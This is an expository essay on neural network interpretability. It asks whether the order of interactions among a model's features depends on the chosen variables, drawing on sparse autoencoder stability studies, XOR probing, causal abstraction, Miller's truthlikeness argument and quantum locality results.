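Four of the researchers then studied the network's weights instead of its activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split all the weights of a network into components that add up to the original, so that any one input needs as few components as possible. They tested this on toy networks. Every component was as large as the whole network, so the method took too much compute for bigger models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) needs less compute because each of its components reads one direction and writes one direction in a single weight matrix.

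*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies the latest version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method requires the output to stay nearly the same after removing any selection of the components that an input does not need. This condition addresses high-order interactions directly. For example, two components might back each other up, so that removing either one has no effect but removing both changes the answer. Twenty unneeded components have more than a million possible selections, too many to try on every input, so training includes a search for the most damaging ones. The condition does not restrict interactions among the components that the input does need.

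Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, also aimed for sparse links but dropped the limit on the number of features. They trained two sparse autoencoders together, one on the input of a feed-forward layer and one on its output. With 32 active features on each side, there are 1,024 slopes, each measuring how a small change in one input feature affects one output feature. The training penalty is proportional to the sum of the slopes' absolute values. In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, a moderate penalty made large slopes much rarer and slightly reduced accuracy. A stronger penalty damaged the reconstruction, mainly on the output side.

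Farnik and colleagues also found that most output features respond linearly when a single input feature changes. For 97.7% of the input-output pairs they tested, the slope almost exactly predicted the effect of a large change. The slopes are therefore a good guide to which features are linked, but they don't show that the effects of different inputs add up. Testing that requires changing at least two input features together, because a a function can be linear in each variable and still contain an interaction. For example, the product xy is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, but it has order two.

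Their control experiment varied the network instead of the dictionary. They applied the same training methods to a transformer whose weights they had reset to random values. The trained network had far fewer large slopes than the random one, both with ordinary autoencoders and with the new kind, and the penalty helped more in the trained network. The links that such methods find therefore reflect something the network has learned, but their number also depends on the dictionary. Researchers can reduce the measured interaction, within limits, by training the dictionary differently and leaving the network unchanged.

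## Which variables does a trained network have?

If a trained network had its own fixed set of variables, we could use them to count the order of every interaction. Researchers have looked for such a set by trying to read properties of a text, and XORs of those properties, directly from a network's activations, and by comparing the dictionaries that different training runs produce for the same network.

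### Reading XORs from activations

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested in a discussion that a language model that represents two properties a and b of a text may also have a variable for their XOR, a ⊕ b, even where it has no apparent use for one. Sam Marks found the idea absurd and ran an experiment in 2024 to refute it, but concluded that Shah was right.

The experiment used LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, and 3,000 statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated ("Oslo is not in Venezuela"). Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement had three yes/no properties: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks recorded the layer 14 activation vector, a list of 5,120 numbers, at each statement's final full stop and trained linear probes on 80% of the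 statements. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. On the other 20%, probes for XORs such as "Alice" ⊕ "not" were always or almost always right.

A probe can reach 75% without any variable for the XOR. If the four combinations of a and b are equally common, a probe for "a or b" is right on three of them and wrong only when both properties hold. Perfect accuracy requires an interaction in the activations themselves. Let m₁₁ be the average activation vector when both properties hold, m₁₀ the average when only a holds, and so on. If each property simply added its own vector, we would have

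m₁₁ + m₀₀ = m₁₀ + m₀₁

and the probe's average sums would obey the same equation. But a perfect XOR probe puts both sums on the right above its threshold and both sums on the left below it. The vector m₁₁ − m₁₀ − m₀₁ + m₀₀ is therefore not zero, which means that the activations have order two in a and b. The argument does not say how long this vector is. A small difference is enough if it is consistent, because the probe can give it a large weight.

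As a control, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", since each word still had its own input vector, but the probe for their XOR did not beat 75%. So the XOR in the real model depended on training. (Some control probes scored below 50%, which puzzled readers. Marks blamed the small, balanced dataset: if true statements about India are too common in the training part, they must be too rare in the test part.)

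### Why probes still generalise

The result created a puzzle, because probes often work on texts unlike those on which researchers trained them. Suppose the activations contain three perpendicular directions, one for A with strength p, one for B, and one for AB, the XOR in ±1 notation, with strength q. Now train a probe for A on texts in which B is always +1. On these texts AB equals A, so the probe cannot tell the two apart and uses both directions in proportion to their strengths. Its sum is then (p² + q²)A. On texts where B is −1, AB equals −A, and the sum becomes

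(p² − q²)A

If the directions are equally strong, the sum is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If A is twice as strong as the XOR, the sum keeps its sign and 60% of its size, so the probe still works.

Marks's data are consistent with the variables having unequal strengths. "Not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components of the activations, and their XOR only from about the sixth onwards. A probe trained to detect truth on the "Alice" statements also worked on the "Bob" statements.

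Transfer from plain to negated statements was worse, and here the XOR has an obvious meaning. "True" ⊕ "negated" is 1 when the city lies in the country named, so it matches truth for plain statements and is the opposite of truth for negated ones. These statements can therefore be described by either "truth" and "negation" or "location matches" and "negation". A linear recoding converts either pair into the other, and a probe trained on plain statements cannot show which pair the model uses.

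### Possible explanations

A model might compute XORs because they are useful. With directions for a, b and a ⊕ b, a later layer can compute any true/false function of the two properties as a weighted sum, so it could help to compute XORs before it is clear which function the text will require. This would explain the XOR of "true" and "negated", but it is a less natural explanation for another XOR that Marks considered, between whether a random text was followed by "true" or "false" and whether the next word was "banana" or "shed".

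The XORs could also be by-products. In one version, an attention head that carries information about both a and b must divide its attention, so it contributes slightly less to a when b is also present. Many of these small effects would add up to a consistent difference that a probe can find. In another version, which Marks thought the most likely, the model has many features that are each weakly correlated with the XOR, and the probe combines them. Marks acknowledged that near-perfect probe accuracy would then be surprising.

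If a, b and their AND can each be read from a network as weighted sums, so can their XOR, because a ⊕ b = a + b − 2ab. The AND can be replaced by any other true/false function of the two bits that is not additive, and ten of the sixteen functions of two bits are not. A model that detects the name "Michael Jordan" from the first and last names therefore also makes the XOR of "Michael" and "Jordan" readable, although it may not use it.

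Newgas (2025) demonstrated this in *Compressed Computation* with a toy network that had 100 on/off inputs, three of them on at a time, and one layer of 1,000 neurons. The network was trained to make the AND of every pair of inputs readable. After training, each neuron had nearly the same positive weight for about three quarters of the inputs and the same negative weight for the others. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes, according to the signs of the two weights. One weighted sum of the four classes gives the AND of the inputs, and others give their XOR or either input alone. In Newgas's worked example, the largest coefficient is 13.3 for the XOR and 4 for a single input. Training methods that penalise large weights would therefore favour the single input, which is another reason why probes generalise.

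Not everyone could repeat Marks's result. One reader tested a different model on product reviews and found probes that were over 90% accurate for "Alice" and for positive sentiment, but at most 75% accurate for their XOR. Another reported that XOR probes on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and at one stage of training. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) compared linear probes on the Pythia models with probes that could also multiply two weighted sums. On a task about agreement between tokens, adding the product raised the AUROC (a score where guessing gets 50 and a perfect probe gets 100) by 17 to 20 points. So models do not have a direction for every relation between two things they represent.

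They could not do so for all larger combinations either. A reply to Marks proved a limit using a theorem by Forster. The proof uses a table with a row for each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits and a column for each parity. Each cell contains the parity's value for that string, +1 or −1. If linear probes can read every parity from vectors of d numbers, each cell's sign is the sign of a dot product of two vectors with d + 1 entries, one for the string and one for the probe. The extra entry accounts for the probe's threshold. Forster's theorem implies that d + 1 must then be at least 2^(n/2), so a model with vectors of 5,120 numbers can make all parities readable for at most 24 freely varying properties. Shah expected XORs of three or more properties to be rare in any case, because they are less useful and less likely to arise by accident.

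### Readable variables and variables in use

Marks measured what a probe can read from the activations, which may differ from what the later layers use. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns that more complex probes may pick up features the network never uses, and recommends changing the representation to see whether the model's performance changes. Marks's probes were of the simplest kind, but the warning applies to them too. Showing that LLaMA uses "Alice" ⊕ "not" would require changing the activations along that feature's direction while holding "Alice" and "not" fixed, and finding an effect on the output.

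The count of interactions depends on whether a later layer reads the XOR direction. If one does, its response to the XOR has order one in the variables at layer 14, and the interaction took place in earlier layers. If none does, the XOR is a variable of the probe, and adding it to the list of variables would lower the order in the description but not in the network's computation.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

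Researchers can train a dictionary without naming the properties in advance, so it might reveal the network's own variables. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether features form a set that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and used two published ones for Gemma 2 2B.

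Stitching compares two dictionaries by moving features from the larger one into the smaller one. A feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma) with some direction in the smaller dictionary replaced its counterparts there. Features with no close counterpart were added, which improved the reconstruction on average. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no counterpart in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". On texts where it is active, the smaller dictionary's error rises by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's. The smaller dictionary is therefore incomplete, and a count of interactions based on it cannot include any that involve "make sure".

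Leask and colleagues then trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary instead of on activations. This meta-dictionary had 2,304 entries and described each direction as a sum of about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein split into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When shown the entries for a feature, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time. The entries also resembled the features of ordinary dictionaries of about the same size.

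Suppose a model's response to Einstein differs from the sum of its responses to scientists, fame, Germany and the rest. As with the Starbucks feature, the difference has order one in the large dictionary and is an interaction in the small one, possibly among all six entries. But the meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variance of the directions. Part of the Einstein direction may therefore be specific to Einstein, in which case the small dictionary would lose some of the information instead of expressing it as an interaction.

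Leask and colleagues attribute combined features in sparse autoencoders to the reward for sparsity. If objects come in three colors and three shapes, an autoencoder can use six features, one for each color and each shape, with two active for each object. It can also use nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Only one of these is active for each object, so the reward favors them when the autoencoder is large. Because the nine features are mutually exclusive, every function of color and shape is additive in them, however strongly color and shape interact in the network.

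### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Even dictionaries of the same size differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random initialization. They paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

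By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Many unshared features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single training run misses some interpretable features.

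Two dictionaries overlap less in their interactions than in their features. If 30% of features are shared and we pick features at random, both members of a pair are shared in 9% of cases and all members of a triple in under 3%. Most interactions found in one dictionary therefore cannot be stated in the features of the other. Pairs of important features may be shared more often than random pairs.

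The threshold is also loose for this purpose. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of 45.6°, and a 45° rotation turns the product xy, a pure interaction, into an additive function. Every feature in two dictionaries could pass the test, and a function could still be a pure interaction in one dictionary's variables and additive in the other's, although many matched features are much closer than the threshold requires.

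### Has the instability been reduced?

Several groups returned to the problem in 2026. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They call a feature stable if a similar direction appears in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%. Feature stability varied greatly with the type of autoencoder.

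| Type of autoencoder | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activations | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the k largest | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Keeps the k largest | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| Learned thresholds | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

The older penalty method gives much more stable features but reconstructs the activations less well. Learned thresholds avoid much of this trade-off. More training also helped, but in the main setting the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a stronger effect of k. After a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable for k = 64, 56% for k = 128 and almost none for k = 256. Statistics from a single training run predicted fairly well which features were stable, so researchers may be able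 to exclude the unstable ones without training many dictionaries.

The unstable features matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for unstable features being active less often, and this still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting the stable ones did. Many unstable features responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Counting interactions only among stable features would therefore be easier to reproduce and would still cover most of what the dictionary captures, but if 52% of features are stable, the count would include only about 27% of all pairs.

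The directions of unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but the space they spanned did. To see how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. Autoencoders reliably found the other 80. Their features for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, because each run divided the plane differently. If the same happens in language models, an interaction's order, when counted using features from such a space, depends on the random seed, even though the space does not.

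They also pooled the features of several dictionaries, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. As a control, they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Stable features largely disappeared, but automatic methods still found convincing descriptions for many of the features. Stability is therefore better evidence of learned structure than a plausible description is.

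### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a correct dictionary exists. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, with positive weights, and that the directions are independent enough for the weights to be recovered. They also assume that every set of K features occurs together, with weights that vary freely. Under these conditions they prove that no other exact dictionary can use fewer than K features per input, and that a smaller exact dictionary must use at least 2K on some inputs.

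The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about combinations. In the example of colored shapes, nothing is both red and blue, and if every blue square is equally blue and equally square, one feature can replace two. The theorem doesn't cover that case. It also doesn't rule out larger dictionaries that use K or more features per input, such as the correct dictionary with some sums of its directions added.

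A second theorem implies that a dictionary too small to hold all the true features should contain the most common ones, so many features should survive as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a whole text into one vector for search. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match, again at a threshold of 0.7, in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

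Some broad features, such as one for words starting with "a", became harder to find as the dictionary grew and then returned in the largest dictionaries. This dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more features per text, so broad features may split largely because the limit on active features is too strict.

Peng and colleagues interpret the relation between small and large dictionaries in the opposite way to Leask and colleagues. One feature in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-entry dictionary responded both to mathematical transforms and to the Transformers films, and they describe it as a mixture of cleaner features from the largest dictionary. Leask and colleagues instead describe the features of large dictionaries as mixtures. Both may be right about their own examples, but if one direction is a sum of others, the equation can be rearranged to express any of them in terms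 of the rest, so we can't tell from the geometry alone which ones are basic.

A large dictionary with both broad and narrow features also makes the order ambiguous. Peng and colleagues counted 114,762 pairs in which one feature is a special case of the other, such as "potatoes" and "food". If "food" is active whenever "potatoes" is, the AND of the two is the same as "potatoes" alone, so it can equally be counted as order two or order one.

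### Features of the activations and features of the model

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have raised an objection that would apply even to a perfectly stable dictionary. They argue that a method that splits up one layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations, which describe how the activations are distributed. These may differ from the features of the model, which its later layers compute with.

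One of their examples is a model that receives two numbers and treats them as unrelated, although together they always lie on a complicated curve. An autoencoder will learn features for short stretches of the curve. These features describe the data well, but nothing in the model depends on them. In another example, later layers read color and shape separately, while the autoencoder learns combined features such as "red square", which hide interactions between color and shape.

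An autoencoder can also miss a variable that the network uses. Suppose a weighted sum q of ten neurons' outputs approximates x², and the next layer depends on those outputs only through q. An autoencoder trained on the ten outputs won't necessarily learn q as a feature. If the next layer applies a nonlinear function to q, the result has order one in q but may have a high order in the features the autoencoder learned.

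Critics replied that researchers can check a feature by changing it and watching the output. This test detects features that have no effect, but it is less good at distinguishing the model's own feature from an overlapping direction, since changing either one will affect the output.

Another reply was that it matters little whether a dictionary contains "red" or "red square", because the effects of "red square" and "red circle" add up to the effect of "red". On this view, a dictionary is meant to translate the model's state into human concepts, and several translations can be useful. The Apollo researchers answered that the same defence would work for individual neurons, since every feature is a weighted sum of neurons. The defence has some merit for understanding a model in general, but it fails for counting interactions, because an interaction's order differs between the two translations.

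The Apollo researchers agreed that autoencoders do not always learn combined features. If five features of one kind and five of another are active at once, representing them separately takes ten active entries, while representing every pair as a combined feature takes 25. But the model may not use the sparser description, and the activations of a single layer cannot show which one it uses. The researchers therefore recommend using information from other layers or from the weights. In the example with x², the gradient of the output with respect to the ten neurons points along q. The Local Interaction Basis used gradients in a similar way, with little success in language models.

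This remedy requires a definition of the model's own features. The Apollo researchers propose defining them as the set that makes the graph of the whole computation as simple as possible, with the fewest links. A feature with few incoming links has low order, so this definition makes it partly true by construction that networks compute through low-order interactions of their own features. Researchers still have to measure how simple the simplest graph is and determine whether several different graphs tie for simplest.

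In the last layer, later computation gives no basis for choosing axes, because only a linear map to the logits remains. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models give identical scores to all outputs, their last activation vectors are related by an invertible linear map and a shift, provided that the vectors and the output weights use all available dimensions. Any such map is possible, since a change in the output weights can undo it. They also show that the only probe families of limited size that remain unchanged under all these maps are the polynomials up to a given total degree. The same maps can change a polynomial's number of product terms and its interaction order.

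## Can one set of variables be justified over another?

Two training runs on the same network can produce different dictionaries, and an interaction may have a different order in each. Anyone making a claim about order therefore needs to justify their choice of variables. Philosophers of science faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they tried to measure how close a false theory comes to the truth.

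### Miller's weather

Karl Popper wanted to show that science can make progress even if all its theories turn out to be false, which requires some false theories to be closer to the truth than others. A simple way to measure a theory's distance from the truth is to count its errors. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, the theory that it is rainy and windy but not hot makes one error, and the theory that it is not hot, not rainy and not windy makes three.

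David Miller objected that the count depends on the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives an example in which weather is "Minnesotan" if it is hot exactly when it is rainy, and "Arizonan" if it is hot exactly when it is windy. Speakers who use "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" can describe the same eight kinds of weather, but they get different counts.

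| | Hot, rainy, windy? | Errors | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan? | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes, yes, yes | 0 | yes, yes, yes | 0 |
| Theory A | no, yes, yes | 1 | no, no, no | 3 |
| Theory B | no, no, yes | 2 | no, yes, no | 2 |
| Theory C | no, no, no | 3 | no, yes, yes | 1 |

The change of language is a linear recoding with two negations, since m = h ⊕ r ⊕ 1 and a = h ⊕ w ⊕ 1. If 1 marks an error, theory A has the error pattern 100 and theory C has 111. The negations flip both the true value and the theory's value, so they don't affect the errors. The recoding therefore turns a pattern (e₁, e₂, e₃) into (e₁, e₁ ⊕ e₂, e₁ ⊕ e₃), which swaps 100 and 111. The number of errors and the order of a parity are both the number of 1s in a string, and linear recodings can change that number. Under every linear recoding, three of the seven wrong theories have one error, three have two and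 one has three, but which theories these are can change. For any two wrong theories, some linear recoding gives the first theory one error and the second three, and another does the opposite.

We can't dismiss the new words as more complicated, because someone who grew up with them would define "rainy" as "hot exactly when Minnesotan" and "windy" as "hot exactly when Arizonan".

Some philosophers reply that certain properties are more basic than others, whatever words we use. David Armstrong leaves it to developed science to find out which ones. But then we would have to know the basic properties before we could judge any theory. If we learn only that it is rainy, theory A makes one fewer error than theory B in the first language, whatever the rest of the weather is like. In the second language, the comparison depends on the rest of the weather, and theory B is closer if the truth is hot,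 rainy and windy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we might get around this problem with evidence about which properties are basic, for example whether they take part in causal relations.

Pavel Tichý agreed that closeness to the truth should survive translation, but denied that the two languages are translations of each other. On this view, a possibility is partly defined by its neighbours, the possibilities that differ from it in one condition. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "not hot, rainy, windy" are neighbours in the first language, but their supposed translations differ in all three conditions, so at least one of the translations must be wrong. But then two groups of researchers could observe the same weather, draw the corresponding conclusions and end up at different distances from the truth, with no common standard to compare them. Avoiding this requires accepting that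 some languages are better than others after all.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Neural networks are well suited to causal tests because researchers can change any part of them. Suppose we think a network follows an algorithm that computes an intermediate variable v. We run the network on two inputs, transfer the value of v from the second run to the first, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Since v may be spread over many neurons, researchers first recode the layer's activations with a one-to-one function, called an alignment map. They then transfer one or more of the new coordinates and convert the result back into activations.

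In one example, a layer stores three bits and the next step outputs their parity. To test the hypothesis that the network first computes v = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and then v ⊕ x₃, we recode the layer as y₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, y₂ = x₂ and y₃ = x₃. The output is y₁ ⊕ y₃, so transferring y₁ always has the predicted effect. But similar recodings also confirm the hypotheses that the network first computes x₁ ⊕ x₃ and that it first computes x₂ ⊕ x₃, so passing the test isn't enough to justify one set of variables over another. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related general point that agreement under all corresponding interventions doesn't reveal where the network represents each variable.

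Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much stronger result. If alignment maps may be as complicated as we like, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
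- The network has a separate neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Because the activations identify the input, the map can recover it, compute the algorithm's variables and put each one in its own coordinate, while the spare coordinates keep the rest of the information. After a transfer, the inverse map must return an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and the third condition guarantees that one exists. The map itself therefore computes the algorithm, just as an arbitrary recoding of bits can turn any balanced function into a single variable by computing that function.

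Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such a map, since the theorem only proves that one exists. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, recording whether the second half of the sentence begins with the first or the second of the two names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the match was perfect even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. These models violate the fifth condition, so the theorem does not apply to them. On a task about comparing pairs of vectors, the most complicated map reached over 80% on an untrained network, where guessing gives about 50%.

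Two other results suggest how to make the method somewhat informative again. First, the nonlinear map failed when the training and test sentences used different names, so it had partly memorised its training material. Second, linear maps tracked the model's learning more closely than nonlinear ones. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map matched it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, while a linear map's success rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

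*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the method along these lines. The meaning of the claim that a network implements an algorithm depends on which operations we accept as evidence, so limiting the operations gives the claim content. As of August 2025, no pretrained language model was known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly, either. But linear representation is an assumption about networks, and the test cannot confirm it if every version of the test relies on it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in the example above, but admit that they cannot justify this formally. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself.

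### Linear maps can mislead too

A year later, some of the same researchers showed that limiting the maps to linear ones is not enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that recognises the gender of a sentence's subject and, separately, chooses between singular and plural verbs. A linear map can make gender appear to control the verb.

Two numbers are enough to show how. Let p be −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and let the model choose a plural verb when q is positive. Both subjects are singular, so q = −1 for each. Changing p alone has no effect on the verb. Now describe the same activations by

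u = p and v = q − 2p

which is an invertible linear map. For "the man", v = −1 + 2 = 1. If we transfer u = +1 from "the woman" and leave v alone, then q = v + 2u = 3, and the model switches to a plural verb. A transfer in the opposite direction gives q = −5, which keeps the verb singular. The variable u is identical to p, and only the other coordinate has changed. What happens when we "change one variable" therefore depends on which others we hold fixed, so it is a fact about the whole set of variables.

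Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the two kinds of input clearly enough and another direction steers the output. Under stricter conditions a pure rotation is enough. In Pythia-1B, a small open language model, they found a map that makes gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

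Their other example was a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, which represents whether to carry the one when Llama 3.1 8B adds two numbers, such as 27 and 64. Searches using rotations had not found it, but a search using a slightly more general linear map did. When they transferred "no carry" from another sum, the answer changed from 91 to 81, as it should if the model carries the one. They then deleted the two directions that the map used, and the model's accuracy on such sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random directions left it at 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on those directions for addition, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

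Causal tests can therefore rule out variables that have no effect, and tests on new inputs and deletions can rule out some that only appear valid, but many sets of variables pass all of these tests. Even if only rotations of the variables were allowed, the order of an interaction would still depend on the choice of variables, because a 45° rotation turns the product xy into a sum of single-variable terms.

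### Letting the interactions choose the variables

Another approach is to prefer the variables that give the interactions a low order. This can justify a choice only if few sets of variables meet the criterion. In *Locality from the Spectrum*, Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017) found that few quantum systems can be divided into parts whose interactions have a low order, and that when such a division exists, it is usually unique.

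The state of a system of n qubits, the quantum version of bits, is described by 2ⁿ complex numbers. The system's Hamiltonian is a matrix that determines its energy levels and how its state changes over time. Dividing the system into qubits amounts to choosing variables, and rotating the space of states with a unitary transformation, the complex-number version of a rotation, gives another division. If we allow all such rotations, only the Hamiltonian's list of 2ⁿ energy levels stays the same. The counterpart of order is locality, and a Hamiltonian is 2-local in a given division if it is a sum of terms that each involve at most two qubits.

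Almost no Hamiltonian is 2-local in any division, much as almost no true/false function of twenty bits has a low order in any linear basis. For ten qubits, a 2-local Hamiltonian has 436 adjustable numbers: one constant, 30 weights for single qubits and 405 for pairs. There are 1,024 energy levels, so 2-local Hamiltonians can produce only a negligible fraction of all possible lists of levels.

The same count makes it plausible that two different 2-local Hamiltonians rarely share their energy levels, but exceptions exist. One is the Ising chain with a magnetic field at right angles to the spins. In the domain-wall variables, the couplings again become single-wall terms, while the field becomes a coupling between neighbouring walls. The Hamiltonian is 2-local in both descriptions, which physicists call dual. (Renumbering the qubits, changing the description within a single qubit, or transposing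 the matrix doesn't count as a new description.)

Cotler and colleagues prove that one example can show that almost all Hamiltonians in a family, such as all 2-local ones on ten qubits, have finitely many duals or none. A Hamiltonian has no duals arbitrarily close by exactly when a certain matrix has the highest possible rank. The matrix's entries depend linearly on the Hamiltonian, and its rank drops only where certain determinants, which are polynomials, are all zero. A polynomial that is nonzero at one point is nonzero almost everywhere. So if one suitable Hamiltonian has no duals nearby, almost all of them have none nearby and only finitely many in total. A second theorem, which uses algebraic geometry over the complex numbers, shows that almost all members of the family have the same number of duals, so one example with none would mean that almost all have none.

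They found the examples by computer. For a random 2-local Hamiltonian on ten qubits, they calculated how each possible local term would shift each energy level. Exactly 30 independent changes left all the levels in place to first order, and these are the three rotations of each qubit. Almost all such Hamiltonians therefore have finitely many duals. To look for Hamiltonians with no duals, they picked 1,000 at random for chains of six qubits in which every neighbouring pair interacts in the same way. For each, they searched from a random starting point for others with the same energy levels. Every search led back to the original or an equivalent one. This is good evidence but not a proof, and the extension to systems of any size is a conjecture.

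### Unique in what sense?

Stoica (2024), in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*, objects that the division cannot be unique. Many rotations leave the Hamiltonian unchanged but move the division, and each of them gives a different division in which the Hamiltonian looks exactly the same. For ten qubits, the rotations that preserve the Hamiltonian have at least 1,024 adjustable parameters, while those that preserve the division have only 31.

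By itself, this doesn't contradict Cotler and colleagues, who count such divisions as equivalent. But Stoica adds that they are not equivalent for a given state. The passage of time is one of the rotations that preserve the Hamiltonian. Two qubits that start out independent usually become entangled as time passes, but if the division moved along with the state, the qubits it defines would stay independent forever. So the energy levels may determine the pattern of interactions without determining which division applies to a given state. Similarly, two dictionaries might have identical tables of interactions but assign different features to the same text.

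Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio (2025), in *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory*, proposed a way to construct a unique division into parts from the Hamiltonian and the state. Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, replied that the method works only if one fixes by hand how entangled the parts are, which amounts to choosing the division.

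For bits and linear recodings, we can answer the question of uniqueness exactly. An additive function with a nonzero weight on each of its n variables is additive in no other basis, apart from reorderings, because its n single variables must become the n new ones. Suppose instead that a function has order two, with a nonzero weight on every single variable and every pair. The nonempty parities of order one or two correspond exactly to the lines joining pairs of n + 1 points, numbered from 0 to n. The line between 0 and i stands for Xᵢ, and the line between two other points i and j stands for XᵢXⱼ. If two lines share an endpoint, the product of their parities is the third side of the triangle. Otherwise, the product has order three or four.

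Suppose the function also has order two in new variables Y₁ to Yₙ. It has as many nonempty parities as there are single variables and pairs, so each Yᵢ and each product YᵢYⱼ must be one of the lines, and so any two of the Yᵢ meet. Lines that all meet each other either pass through a common point or form a triangle, and a triangle is impossible because the product of its sides is 1. The new variables are therefore the n lines through one of the n + 1 points. **Such a function has order two in exactly n + 1 sets of variables**, if we ignore reordering.

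For twenty bits this means 21 sets out of about 2³³⁷, so low order narrows the choice enormously, but not always to one set. With the weather variables there are four sets. The lines through the point for "hot" are H, HR and HW, which apart from signs are "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan". A law of the weather that involves all singles and pairs has order two in both of Miller's languages, so its order gives no reason to prefer either.

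The analogy with neural networks is limited in other ways. The results for qubits and bits assume a fixed number of variables, but a dictionary can grow, and a redundant dictionary allows several descriptions of the same function. The results also concern exact order, while networks have at best approximately low order. Cotler and colleagues leave the approximate version of their question open. "Almost all" refers to weights chosen at random, and training may well favour special cases like the Ising chain.

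### Charging for definitions

The parity of ten bits is simple to write once we have a variable equal to it, but only because we have already defined that variable. We can account for this by measuring the total length of the description, including both the definitions of new variables and the function written in terms of them. By this measure, the best variables are those that make the total shortest.

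We can measure description length with a code that describes a parity over twenty binary variables by stating its order, from 0 to 20, and then which set of that size it uses. Stating the order takes log₂ 21 = 4.4 bits. In total, a single variable takes 8.7 bits, a pair takes 12.0 and the parity of ten particular variables takes 21.9. If we instead define that ten-variable parity once as a twenty-first variable, each use of it takes 8.9 bits.

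| Outputs that equal the ten-bit parity | Without a new variable | With a new variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 bits | 30.7 bits |
| 2 | 43.8 bits | 39.6 bits |
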